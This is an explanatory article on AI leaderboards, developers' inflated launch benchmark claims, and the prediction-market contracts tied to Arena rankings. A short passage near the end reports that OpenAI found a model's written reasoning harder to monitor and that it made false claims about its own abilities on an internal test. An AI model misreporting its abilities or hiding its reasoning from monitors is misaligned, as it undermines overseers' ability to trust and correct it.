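A single capability number also doesn't show specialization. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. An Epoch analysis cited by Ho and colleagues found that two numbers per model explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is close to general capability, and the second is high for models that are good at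 code but weak at vision and mathematics, a pattern the analysis's author called "Claudiness".

### Uncertainty at the top of the Epoch index

In the 2025 paper, GPT-5 at high effort had a capability of 2.65, and OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 tied at 2.51. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so GPT-5's lead equaled about three months of progress. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other.

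The public index uses larger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147.1 (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, so o3's lead is likely but not certain. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 with a wider interval (151.5 to 158.4), and most of the extra width was above the score. This is probably because easy tests can establish a model's minimum strength, but only hard ones can rule out that it is stronger.

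There are few such tests. The newsletter datamager applied a method similar to Ho and colleagues' to Artificial Analysis's data, found only two tests whose difficulty exceeded the best models' ability, and recommended keeping at least three. Ho and colleagues caution that the method tends to overestimate a new benchmark's difficulty when nearly every model fails it.

ProPakistani reported that in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 ranked first of 198 models on the Epoch index, with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. The leading score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a one-point lead represents less than a month of progress. If the intervals around these two scores were nearly as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's, the index could hardly separate the two models.

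Epoch also recalculates all scores when it adds models or benchmarks, and earlier scores can shift by a few points, according to Globaia, which charts the index. A one-point lead could therefore disappear without any new result for either model. Epoch now uses each model's best result across all its settings, Aigazine reports. This slightly favors models that Epoch has tested at many settings, much as private testing on Arena favors developers that test many variants.

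Artificial Analysis now has an index of this kind too, the Progress Index. It puts models released years apart on one scale, whereas version 5 of the company's Intelligence Index covers only the newest models and so can't show progress over several years. The Progress Index uses item response theory, the method behind many school and university tests. In its standard form, the theory estimates how hard each question is from who got it right, but Epoch uses only a model's average score on each benchmark. The charts in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* show each model at its highest-scoring effort setting. The Progress Index is better for comparing a model with one from two years earlier, while the Intelligence Index makes it easier to see how much each test contributed to a score.

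### What indexes are good for

An index's ranking is most convincing when it stays the same under different weights. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis published eight indexes for particular industries, each with its own selection and weighting of tests. Claude Fable 5, which had led the main index by four points, came first in all eight, according to The Decoder. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had been one point apart on the main index, and their order changed between industries. Opus 4.8 came second in six and GPT-5.5 in the other two.

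Combining tests also seems to capture something that single tests miss. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with a separate measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long those tasks take a person. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The capability scores explained 85% of the variation in task length (on a logarithmic scale), while the median individual benchmark explained 62%. The comparison covered at most a few dozen models, but it suggests that the combined score is more than an average of unrelated skills.

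The strongest argument for indexes is that a program or an answer key can check many of the answers, whereas voters on a chat site rarely have the time or knowledge to check a long piece of code or a physics calculation. Tasks in the Intelligence Index can also take hundreds of steps, so it is a better guide than a text leaderboard for a company that wants an agent to do long tasks. The index is a poor guide to conversation, and because it is mainly text and in English, it doesn't cover images or other languages well.

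### Indexes and Arena in November 2026

The two kinds of ranking sometimes agree. GPT-5 at high effort led both the Intelligence Index and Arena's default text leaderboard in August 2025. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic led both, with Fable 5.1 on the index and Fable 5 on Arena.

By November, the Intelligence Index and Arena's text leaderboard ranked OpenAI very differently. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in the middle of the month that GPT-6.2 Astra had entered the index in second place. Arena's text leaderboard for 16 to 22 November had no OpenAI model in the top ten. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been too new for Arena to list, but GPT-6 Astra, which had shared first place on the index in September, was also missing from the top ten.

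Google most likely held first place on the index. Artificial Analysis had called Gemini 4 Carbon "the new #1" on 28 October, and on 18 November it reported that Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Carbon at about 17% lower cost per task. If no other company had overtaken Carbon by then, Neon led the index while Carbon led Arena, where Neon was third. The choice of leaderboard would then have changed the answer to a question about the best model, but not to one about the best company.

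On the Epoch index, Fable 5's lead from June had probably ended by November. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, but by mid-2026 no later model had led it for much more than three months.

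## Launch claims: how developers present their own models as the best

When xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, it advertised a score of 93.3% on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The exam was only a week old, so its questions were unlikely to be in the model's training data. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) also claimed "leading performance" in academic tests and user preferences.

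But Grok 3 had 64 attempts at each question, and xAI counted only the most common answer, a method the post labeled "cons@64", short for consensus. On single attempts, OpenAI's o3-mini led with 86.6% at high effort, followed by the smaller Grok 3 mini with 82% and Grok 3 with 77.3%, according to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025). Grok 3 also scored slightly below OpenAI's older o1 at medium effort, according to Tech Edition (2025).

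xAI replied that OpenAI had presented results in misleading ways too. Tech Edition notes that OpenAI had mainly done so when comparing its own models with each other. Counting a consensus of 64 answers is a legitimate way to measure a model, but the rivals need the same 64 attempts.

xAI compared Grok 3 with four models from Google, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic on eight tests, with reasoning turned off. Grok 3 led on seven and trailed Google's Gemini 2.0 by 0.7 points on the eighth, a test of factual questions.

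### How extra attempts raise a score

Suppose a model solves each task with a 40% chance. If it has one attempt at each, it will score about 40%. If it has four independent attempts and a single success is enough, its expected score is

1 − 0.6⁴ = 1 − 0.13 = 87%

A rival that solves 60% of tasks on one attempt is clearly better. But a table that compared the first model's best of four attempts with the rival's single attempt would show the first model 27 points ahead.

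The best of four attempts is useful only if somebody can tell which one succeeded. A programmer can often do this by running the code, but a patient with four different answers to a medical question can't. Consensus picks the most common answer, so nobody has to recognize the right one. If the model is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are all different, the right answer will almost always be the most common among 64 answers. If it makes the same mistake the other 60% of the time, the right answer will be the most common only about one time in 20.

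The 87% figure also holds only if all the tasks are equally hard for the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the launch post for that model, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. If Sol had had the same chance on every task, it would have solved 96% within four attempts. Sol evidently had almost no chance on many of the tasks. 87% is therefore the most that a model averaging 40% could reach in four independent attempts.

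### GPT-5 and the 23 omitted tasks

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) claimed the best results so far in mathematics, coding, image understanding and health. The main coding figure was 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 tasks, of which OpenAI ran only 477. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists the other 23 and says their solutions didn't reliably pass on OpenAI's machines.

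GPT-5's score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means it solved about 357. On the full set of 500, it would have scored between 71.4% (357/500), if it had failed all 23 missing tasks, and 76% (380/500), if it had solved them all. That range could easily change the order of models a point or two apart.

The true effect was probably much smaller, because OpenAI left the tasks out for technical reasons rather than because GPT-5 had failed them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes such omissions as fairly common. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though it later fixed the problems and ran all 500. Epoch itself leaves out 16. Removing those 16 would lower GPT-5 mini's score on one public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

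Other choices probably mattered more. OpenAI ran the models at high reasoning effort and gave GPT-5 a short extra prompt about checking its solutions thoroughly. OpenAI said the same prompt didn't help its older model o3. The software that runs the model on the tasks, often called a scaffold or harness, can matter even more. It controls which tools the model has, what the model sees after each step and how much it can remember. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, switching this software changed GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%.

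The tables in OpenAI's post introducing GPT-5 to developers compare eight OpenAI models and no rivals. To check the claim that GPT-5 was state of the art, readers had to find competitors' scores elsewhere, and those scores often came from tests run with different software and prompts. The post highlighted GPT-5's 96.7% on the telecom part of τ2-bench, a test of customer service, where o3 had scored 58.2%. On the airline part, which appears only in the tables, GPT-5 scored 62.6%, below o3's 64.8%.

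At high effort, GPT-5 still led two independent rankings that month, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and Arena's default text leaderboard. The claim that it was the best model was reasonable at that setting, even though the SWE-bench figure was weak evidence for it.

### GPT-6 Astra and its surrounding software

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI's table compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on dozens of tests, but left many cells empty. Each score was the highest at any effort setting, according to a note below the table.

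Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The same row of the table listed Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's own software. The other two scores came from the standard software of ARC Prize, which runs the test.

The standard software lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write down. OpenAI's version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores with both:

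| Reasoning effort | Standard software | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard software, Astra's best score was 62.7%, which reduces its lead over Opus 5 from about 70 points to 32, still a very large lead. Going from low to maximum effort more than triples the score with the standard software but hardly changes it with OpenAI's settings.

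OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's launch, reports that these settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the test's public games. The 7.8% in the launch table therefore makes Astra's improvement over Sol look larger than it was. Opus 5 may also do much better with other software. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect score for Opus 5, but the company was promoting its own software, which may handle more of the task for the model than OpenAI's does.

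OpenAI argues that its settings match how people use the model in its products, which is a good reason to publish the higher score. ARC Prize keeps the standard version to compare models under the same conditions, and now reports both scores. Because the launch table compares companies, it should have used the standard scores, or at least shown them alongside.

Tools and additional agents cause similar problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% alone, 38.6% with tools such as web search, and 44.4% in a version that uses several agents, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. A month later, GPT-5 scored 24.8% without tools. The two models were about level without tools, but comparing Grok's highest advertised score with that GPT-5 score would have shown a gap of almost 20 points. The computer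 running the test can also affect the score. Anthropic explains that under a strict memory limit, a brief spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

### Figures that changed after publication

The scores in OpenAI's launch post for Astra also changed during the launch. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, Astra stayed at 97.6%, while the score listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours, rose to 83% the next day, and later returned to 87.8%. Astra's lead doubled from about 10 points to 20 before shrinking back to 10. The scores are consistent with a set of about 41 problems, so the largest change amounted to four problems.

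OpenAI said it had made fixes to give its best estimates and that most scores vary by a few percentage points between runs. Some corrections favored Anthropic, whose Fable 5.1 gained 1.5 points on a health test. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 also changed, from 98.6% in a draft OpenAI sent to journalists to 99.9% later. According to ARC Prize's figures, the first score came from maximum effort and the second from high effort, so OpenAI may just have switched to the higher-scoring setting.

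Choosing the best of several runs inflates a score, just as choosing the best of several private variants does on Arena. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that developers can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that this helps their marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which works on benchmarks, was not surprised by late changes but wanted companies to say what they had changed. Readers could then tell whether a company had corrected an error or was trying to get a better score.

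### Choosing the tests and the rivals

Developers can find some test on which almost any new model leads. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release. A few, including GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025, were common enough to compare many models. Developers change benchmarks partly because new models need harder tests, but a test that only one company reports can't show that its model beats the others.

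In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Astra's launch table six months later had six rows for coding, but none for SWE-bench Pro.

The table included results that were bad for Astra. The post called Astra the best model for software engineering to date, but Astra trailed at least one Claude model in three of the six coding rows, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. It also scored 61.2 on the Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5.1's 65.7. Oh (2026) argues in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* that a claim to be state of the art suggests a model is meaningfully better on most tasks, which a slightly higher average can't establish. Astra had large leads on some tests and none on others, so whether it was the "most intelligent" model depended on which tests a reader cared about.

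According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis Benchmarks*, Artificial Analysis first found GPT-6 Astra about level with its predecessor on the Intelligence Index and behind Fable 5.1 on coding. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026), using the revised index, had Astra tied with Fable 5.1 on both measures. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which OpenAI had left out of its comparison, scored one point more than Sol on the revised index.

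Some claims are harder to test because they are broad. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 as a rival to the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which is not quite a claim to be the best. The model entered Arena's web development board in ninth place and its agent board in eighteenth, and neither result supports calling it the best. Arena lists several models and settings per company, so ninth place can still mean that only a few companies are ahead. "Rival" is therefore a fair description for building websites but a generous one for agents.

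### Why independent results come later

Outside testers usually need access through an API, a connection that lets their programs send thousands of questions automatically. When xAI announced Grok 3, it offered the model to subscribers in its apps and promised an API "in the coming weeks". Artificial Analysis still lists the reasoning version of Grok 3 as "Not available", with no measured results. Astra was available to only a limited set of organizations on its first day.

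Once testers have access, they have to get the model working properly. Epoch AI found that some services cut off answers, returned empty ones or ignored the effort setting, and that newer models had more of these problems than established ones. An unexpectedly low score may therefore come from a faulty connection. Testers often have to reproduce a known score before they can trust a new one, which takes time and money. ARC Prize's six runs of Astra with the standard software cost about $240,000 in total. Arena also has to wait for at least 1,000 votes on a model.

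Independent tests can come months after a launch claim. In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath's problems. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch AI measured about 10% in April 2025. OpenAI had tested a pre-release version, and the set of problems had since changed, so the gap doesn't prove that the first figure was false. But people had spent four months discussing a score that didn't apply to the released model.

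Until outside results arrive, early reports of a new leader must rely mostly on the developer's figures. Developers can avoid the delay by giving testers access before the launch, as OpenAI evidently did with ARC Prize. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes to extend this by having outside organizations produce every benchmark score in a model release. Outside testing is still uncommon. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found third-party results in only eight. In a separate count, it found that eight reports had rerun the rival models under one setup, while 22 had copied some or all of the rivals' scores from elsewhere.

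### How far developers' scores are from independent ones

Epoch AI tested eight models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and found no statistically significant differences between its results and the published scores. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. For Grok 4, the published score was 87.5% and Epoch's was 87%. Across the seven models whose developers had published a score, the developer's figure was about 1.1 points higher on average. The comparison could have missed small exaggerations, because it included only one model per developer and each measurement had an error of two to three points.

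SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a broader study, found a larger gap. It compared 194 pairs of scores, one from the developer and one independent, for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6), and the gap didn't differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

The study's method leaves some doubt about the exact size of the gap. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, language models did much of the matching, and an audit found problems with the choice of model variants and the conversion of scores. The page also describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which contradicts the figure of 5.0. The two studies are still compatible, because GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test on which the setup usually matters little, whereas a test that needs tools and special software gives a developer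 many more settings to optimize. Those settings could produce a five-point gap without any false reporting.

Exaggeration matters most when a table compares the developer's own best results with independent scores for its rivals. If all the scores come from the companies that made the models, some of the exaggeration cancels out. Launch figures can also understate a lead. In OpenAI's table, Astra led Fable 5.1 by 57.9% to 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but Artificial Analysis later measured 59% and 52%.

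### What only the developer can measure

Developers can run tests that outsiders can't. OpenAI tested Astra without its usual safeguards to see whether it could turn known software flaws into working attacks, which the released version refuses to do. Astra scored 100% on an existing test, but its training data may have included some of the flaws in that test, so OpenAI built a new one from 20 flaws in Google's Chrome browser from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it. This lower score is probably a better measure of how well Astra can exploit new flaws, and no public leaderboard included it.

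Launch posts can also contain findings that a ranking would not show, including unfavorable ones. OpenAI reported, for example, that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. Companies can also test models on private tasks that nobody can train on in advance, such as moving databases between systems as part of their own work.

These results are better for comparing a company's new model with its old one than for deciding which company's model is best. The new test of Chrome flaws had no scores for rival models. OpenAI left Anthropic's Fable models out of three biology and chemistry tests because the models refused most of the questions. Private tests are also hard to judge from outside. OpenAI reported that Astra made false claims about its own abilities in 4.2% of cases on an internal test, but Reuel and Hardy pointed out that the accompanying technical document didn't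 give the number of test items.

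## Monthly betting contracts on the best AI model, August 2025 to December 2026

Polymarket and Kalshi settle their monthly contracts on the best AI model by checking Arena's text leaderboard, with style control off, at a fixed hour at the end of each month. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the company or model it names is in first place, and a "No" share pays $1 if it isn't.

Traders in Polymarket's main contract bet on companies, such as Google or Anthropic. On Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, traders bet on individual models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon.

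### The rules for December 2026

The table combines DeFi Rate's account of the December rules with Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the exchange's own terms for these contracts.

| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| A share names | A company | One model |
| Check time on 31 December | Noon Eastern Time | 10 a.m. Eastern Time |
| Models ordered by | Rank column | Rank (UB), the interval rank |
| If ranks are equal | Higher score, including decimals | Higher score |
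| If scores are equal too | Alphabetical order of companies | More votes, then earlier release |
| AutoEval entries | Don't count | No rule |
| Arena is down at the check time | First reading after the site returns | Kalshi decides the payouts if it can't establish a result that day |
| Arena closes for good | "Other" wins | Kalshi decides the payouts |

The difference most likely to matter is that Polymarket traders bet on companies, while Kalshi traders bet on models. In late November, Google had the top three models in the table without style control. If Gemini 4 Argon overtakes Carbon by the end of December, a Google share on Polymarket still wins, but a Carbon share on Kalshi loses. Buying every Claude model listed on Kalshi also isn't equivalent to buying an Anthropic share on Polymarket, because a Claude model that Kalshi hasn't listed could win.

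The two-hour gap can also make the two markets settle differently. If Arena updates its table at 11 a.m. and a new model enters in first place, Kalshi will already have checked the old table, and its terms ignore later revisions. Polymarket will use the new table and may pay out on a different company.

Polymarket and Kalshi can settle a close finish differently even when they use the same table. Suppose one model has 1520.4 points from 4,000 votes and another has 1519.6 points from 20,000. Arena shows both at 1520, and they share an interval rank of 1. Polymarket uses the decimals and pays out on the first model's company. Kalshi's terms don't mention decimals. If Kalshi goes by the displayed scores, they tie, and the model with 20,000 votes wins. Such finishes should be uncommon. If the gap between the top two models is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 points, they will show the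 same whole number about 5% of the time.

Polymarket and Kalshi could also settle differently because of AutoEval entries, which let Arena list a model before people have voted on it. If one led the table on 31 December, Polymarket would pay out on the highest-ranked model without that label, while Kalshi's terms, as written, would count the entry. A model that new might have no Kalshi contract, in which case every listed contract would settle "No".

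Kalshi's terms are out of date. They name LMSYS as the source of the ranking, although Arena moved out of LMSYS in 2024, and their example of a model is Gemini-Exp-1206, an experimental model from December of that year. They don't mention style control, so the choice of table must come from the individual contract. They order models by Rank (UB), a label Arena no longer uses for its main column. One clause covers changes to a model's name, but none covers changes to the name of a leaderboard or column.

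The terms also set a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per model for each member. On US exchanges, an accountability level is normally a threshold above which the exchange can ask a trader to explain a position, not a strict limit. It gives Kalshi a reason to look at anyone who holds enough to make manipulating the votes worthwhile.

### How Polymarket's wording changed

From August 2025 to April 2026, Polymarket's rule for the main contract was that the company with the highest-scoring model won, with ties broken by alphabetical order of company name. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* reproduces the rule's wording. In a tie, Anthropic would have beaten Google, and Google would have beaten OpenAI and xAI.

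Polymarket changed the rule in late April 2026. A contract for 24 April, reproduced in Accrue's *Top AI model on April 24?*, ordered models by score. A contract for 1 May, copied in Orrery's *Will any other model be the best AI model on May 1, 2026?*, ordered them by rank. The company contract for 30 April still used score, as Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of April?* shows, so contracts that ended a day apart used different columns of the same table.

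Polymarket's *Which company has the best AI model end of May?* gives the new order in full. The company with the best-ranked model wins. If ranks are equal, the higher score wins, counting any decimals in the data behind the table. If the scores are still equal, which should almost never happen with decimals, alphabetical order decides.

Polymarket's contract for 20 June didn't exclude AutoEval entries, but the one for 31 August did. It opened on 14 August, two weeks after Arena announced AutoEval. It also linked directly to the page without style control, whereas earlier contracts had linked to the ordinary text leaderboard with an instruction to turn style control off, which was easy to overlook. Some traders deliberately bet on the version with style control on. Polymarket has run contracts on that version, including a 2025 company contract that Accrue's *Which company has top AI model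 end of September?* reproduces.

Polymarket also changed what would happen if Arena shut down permanently. Under the May rules, Polymarket would turn to another, unnamed source, but under the rules for December, "Other" wins. A separate long-running Polymarket contract, *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, still uses the older wording. If Arena closed for good in December, that contract and the December one could have different winners.

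Polymarket's smaller contracts on individual models needed a rule for new releases. In April, the list of outcomes included placeholders for them. In Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?*, "Model A" had become Meta's Muse Spark and "Model B" had become GLM-5.1, while other placeholders were still unassigned. Since May, Polymarket has not added models after a contract opens, and any unlisted model counts as "Other". A trader who expects a surprise release can therefore bet on "Other" without knowing the model's name.

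The rules also break ties between models alphabetically as a last resort, and they explicitly place claude-opus-4-6 before claude-opus-4-6-thinking. Both are configurations of the same Anthropic model, but the second reasons more before answering. On 17 April, traders gave the thinking version a 95.4% chance of leading and the plain version 0.8%, so bettors had to pick the right configuration as well as the right model.

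### Why ordering by rank leaves first place unchanged

The switch from score to rank sounds important, because the interval rank lets several models share first place. But the model with the highest score always has an interval rank of 1. A model's interval rank gets worse only when another model's whole interval lies above its own, and no interval can lie wholly above that of the top scorer:

rival's lower end ≤ rival's score ≤ highest score ≤ top scorer's upper end

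The top scorer therefore always has rank 1, alone or shared, and its higher score breaks any tie. The old and new rules pick the same winner unless the displayed scores are equal, in which case the old rule used alphabetical order and the new one compares decimals. The same reasoning applies to Kalshi, which has always ranked by interval first and score second.

Second and third place are different. In this invented example, C has few votes and therefore a wide interval:

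| Model | Score | Interval | Interval rank | Place by score | Place by rank, then score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1520 ±3 | 1517–1523 | 1 | 1st | 1st |
| B | 1512 ±3 | 1509–1515 | 2 | 2nd | 3rd |
| C | 1508 ±12 | 1496–1520 | 1 | 3rd | 2nd |

A's whole interval lies above B's, so B has an interval rank of 2. C's interval overlaps A's, so C shares rank 1 with A and ranks above B despite scoring four points lower. The betting contract *Which company has the third best AI model end of May?* uses the new wording, and a model like C could change who gets paid.

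If the Rank column shows the raw rank, as it does now, the change doesn't affect any model's place, because B is second under either rule. Polymarket's rules use the term "Rank" without defining it, but their tie-breaker would hardly be necessary if every model had a different rank, so whoever wrote them may have had the old interval rank in mind.

The later exclusion of AutoEval entries creates a small gap in the proof. Suppose an AutoEval entry scores 1530 ±3, and the two best models with human votes score 1520 ±4 and 1515 ±13. The AutoEval entry's interval starts at 1527, which is above the top of the 1520 model's interval (1524) but below the top of the 1515 model's (1528), so the 1515 model has the better interval rank. If Polymarket ignored the AutoEval entry but kept the printed interval ranks, the 1515 model would beat the 1520 model. This flaw in Polymarket's wording has no effect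 with the column Arena chose, because raw ranks always follow the scores.

Google had the three top-ranked models in November, so the outcome of a third-place contract would have depended on how its rule was read. If the contract pays out on the owner of the third-ranked model, Google would have taken both first and third place. If only each company's best model counts, third place would have gone to another company. The first reading fits the contract's wording better, but someone who reads only the title could easily expect the second.

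### Fifteen months of results

The table shows the results that DeFi Rate collected from the two sites, with trading volume in millions of dollars.

| Month | Polymarket winner | Volume | Kalshi winner | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Google | 7.50 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 |
| September 2025 | Google | 2.92 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 |
| October 2025 | Google | 4.66 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 |
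| November 2025 | Google | 7.48 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.81 |
| December 2025 | Google | 36.33 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 |
| January 2026 | Google | 28.97 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.54 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | 22.46 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.23 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | 16.22 | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 0.56 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | 21.09 | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 1.41 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | 11.88 | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 0.90 |
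| June 2026 | Anthropic | 22.32 | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 0.06 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | 8.23 | None listed | 1.69 |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | 3.27 | Claude Opus 5 Max | 0.16 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | 4.24 | None listed | 0.25 |
| October 2026 | Google | 4.24 | None listed | 0.10 |

Google won on Polymarket for the first six months, Anthropic for the next eight, and then Google again. Google won in August 2025 even though OpenAI's GPT-5 led the version of the table that the contract didn't use. In all 12 months when a listed model won on Kalshi, the company that made it also won on Polymarket, so the two sites' different rules have not yet produced contradictory results.

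The winning company changed only twice, but the winning model changed at least five times. In March, the winner changed only from the plain version of Claude Opus 4.6 to the thinking version. This didn't affect people who had bet on Anthropic, but a Kalshi trader who stayed with February's winning model lost.

The November 2026 figures end on the 24th, six days before the check. On that date, Polymarket traders gave Google a 97.25% chance and Anthropic 1.45%. Google models held the top three places, and a rival would have had to pass all three within a week, so Google very probably won November too. Traders had exchanged only about $1.95 million on the two sites' November contracts by the 24th.

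### What the trading volumes mean

Over the 15 months, traders exchanged about $202 million on Polymarket's monthly company contracts and $12 million on Kalshi's model contracts. The two totals aren't strictly comparable. Kalshi's figures count every share at its face value of $1, so a share bought for 5 cents still adds a dollar to the volume. For Polymarket, DeFi Rate uses the total that Polymarket reports for each event.

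A contract can also have a large trading volume when its outcome looks nearly certain. When the April 2026 contract had reached $20.9 million, Anthropic was at 99%, but its shares accounted for only $1.9 million, or 9%, of the trading. Another $3.9 million had been traded on OpenAI, which had a 0.8% chance, and $3.2 million on DeepSeek, which had 0.1%. Some of this trading may have come from earlier in the month, when the outcome was less certain, and some from people buying "No" shares for a tiny, nearly safe return. At those prices, a "No" share on DeepSeek cost 99.9 cents and would pay $1 if DeepSeek didn't win.

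Reported totals differ between sites. For Polymarket's May contract, one tracking site lists $6 million in volume from 10,893 traders, or about $550 each, while DeFi Rate lists $11.9 million for the same month. The tracking site may have recorded its figure before the month ended, or it may count trades differently.

Contracts on single models attract far less money. Polymarket's *Will claude-opus-4-7-thinking have the best AI model on May 8, 2026?* had 47 traders and $2,239 in volume. In a market that small, the price can reflect the opinion of one or two people, and a single order can move it sharply.

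### The winners that Kalshi hadn't listed

In July, September and October 2026, all of Kalshi's contracts settled "No". Kalshi listed only three models in October, and none of them came first. Polymarket's results show which company made each winning model, and release dates help identify the model.

September's winner was probably Claude Opus 5.5. According to 杨, it took first place on 27 September, and Google's Argon passed it four days later, about a day after Polymarket's check on 30 September. 杨's scores appear to come from the default table, but the dates fit Anthropic's win in the table without style control. Claude Opus 5.5 could easily have been missing from Kalshi's list because it reached the top only three days before the check.

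杨 reports that Carbon entered the leaderboard two days before the check, which would make it October's winner. IT之家's weekly tables suggest that Carbon entered only in November, in which case Argon won. Carbon is more likely to have won, because the model catalogue LLM Reference already listed it on 28 October. By then Argon had been on the leaderboard for a month, so Kalshi had had more time to list Argon than Carbon.

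The July winner is harder to identify. It was a Claude model, most likely either Claude Fable 5, which was in Arena's table by early July, or Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released that month. At the end of August, Opus 5 Max ranked above Fable 5 in the table without style control. If Arena had listed Opus 5 by 31 July, it probably won that month too. Otherwise, Fable 5 is the better guess. In either case, Claude Opus 4.6, which had won the previous five months in one version or another, had presumably lost its lead.

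Such months can be very profitable for someone who buys "No" on every listed model. Suppose Kalshi lists three models, and "Yes" shares in them cost 60, 25 and 10 cents. If the "No" prices are what remains of each dollar, one "No" share in each model costs

40 + 75 + 90 = 205 cents

If a listed model wins, two of the three shares pay out and the trader gets $2.00, a loss of 5 cents. If none wins, the trader gets $3.00, a profit of 95 cents. Leaving out fees, the bet breaks even when there is a 5% chance that no listed model wins. No listed model won in three of the 15 months (20%), and all three were among the last four months.

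The prices in the example are invented, so it doesn't prove that Kalshi's traders ignored the risk. The real prices may have left more room for an unlisted winner. But if Kalshi's prices add up to 100%, reading them as probabilities leaves no chance for a model that Kalshi hasn't listed. Polymarket's model contracts avoid this problem by giving "Other" its own price.

### Who decides when traders disagree

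Kalshi settles its own contracts. Its terms require it to pay out no later than the day after the check unless it is reviewing the outcome, which it can choose to do at its sole discretion. If it can't establish a result on the day, its rulebook lets it determine the payouts. This process is quick and makes clear who is responsible, but traders have to trust Kalshi's judgment.

Polymarket leaves disputes to UMA, a blockchain system with its own digital token. Somebody proposes a result, which stands if nobody challenges it. A result can face two challenges before the question goes to a vote of UMA's token holders, according to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale*. Holders with more tokens have more voting power, and the vote decides who gets paid.

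The system depends on somebody noticing a mistake in time. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute* mentions a baseball contract that paid out on the wrong team. UMA blamed a technical glitch and the lack of any dispute over the result, and promised refunds.

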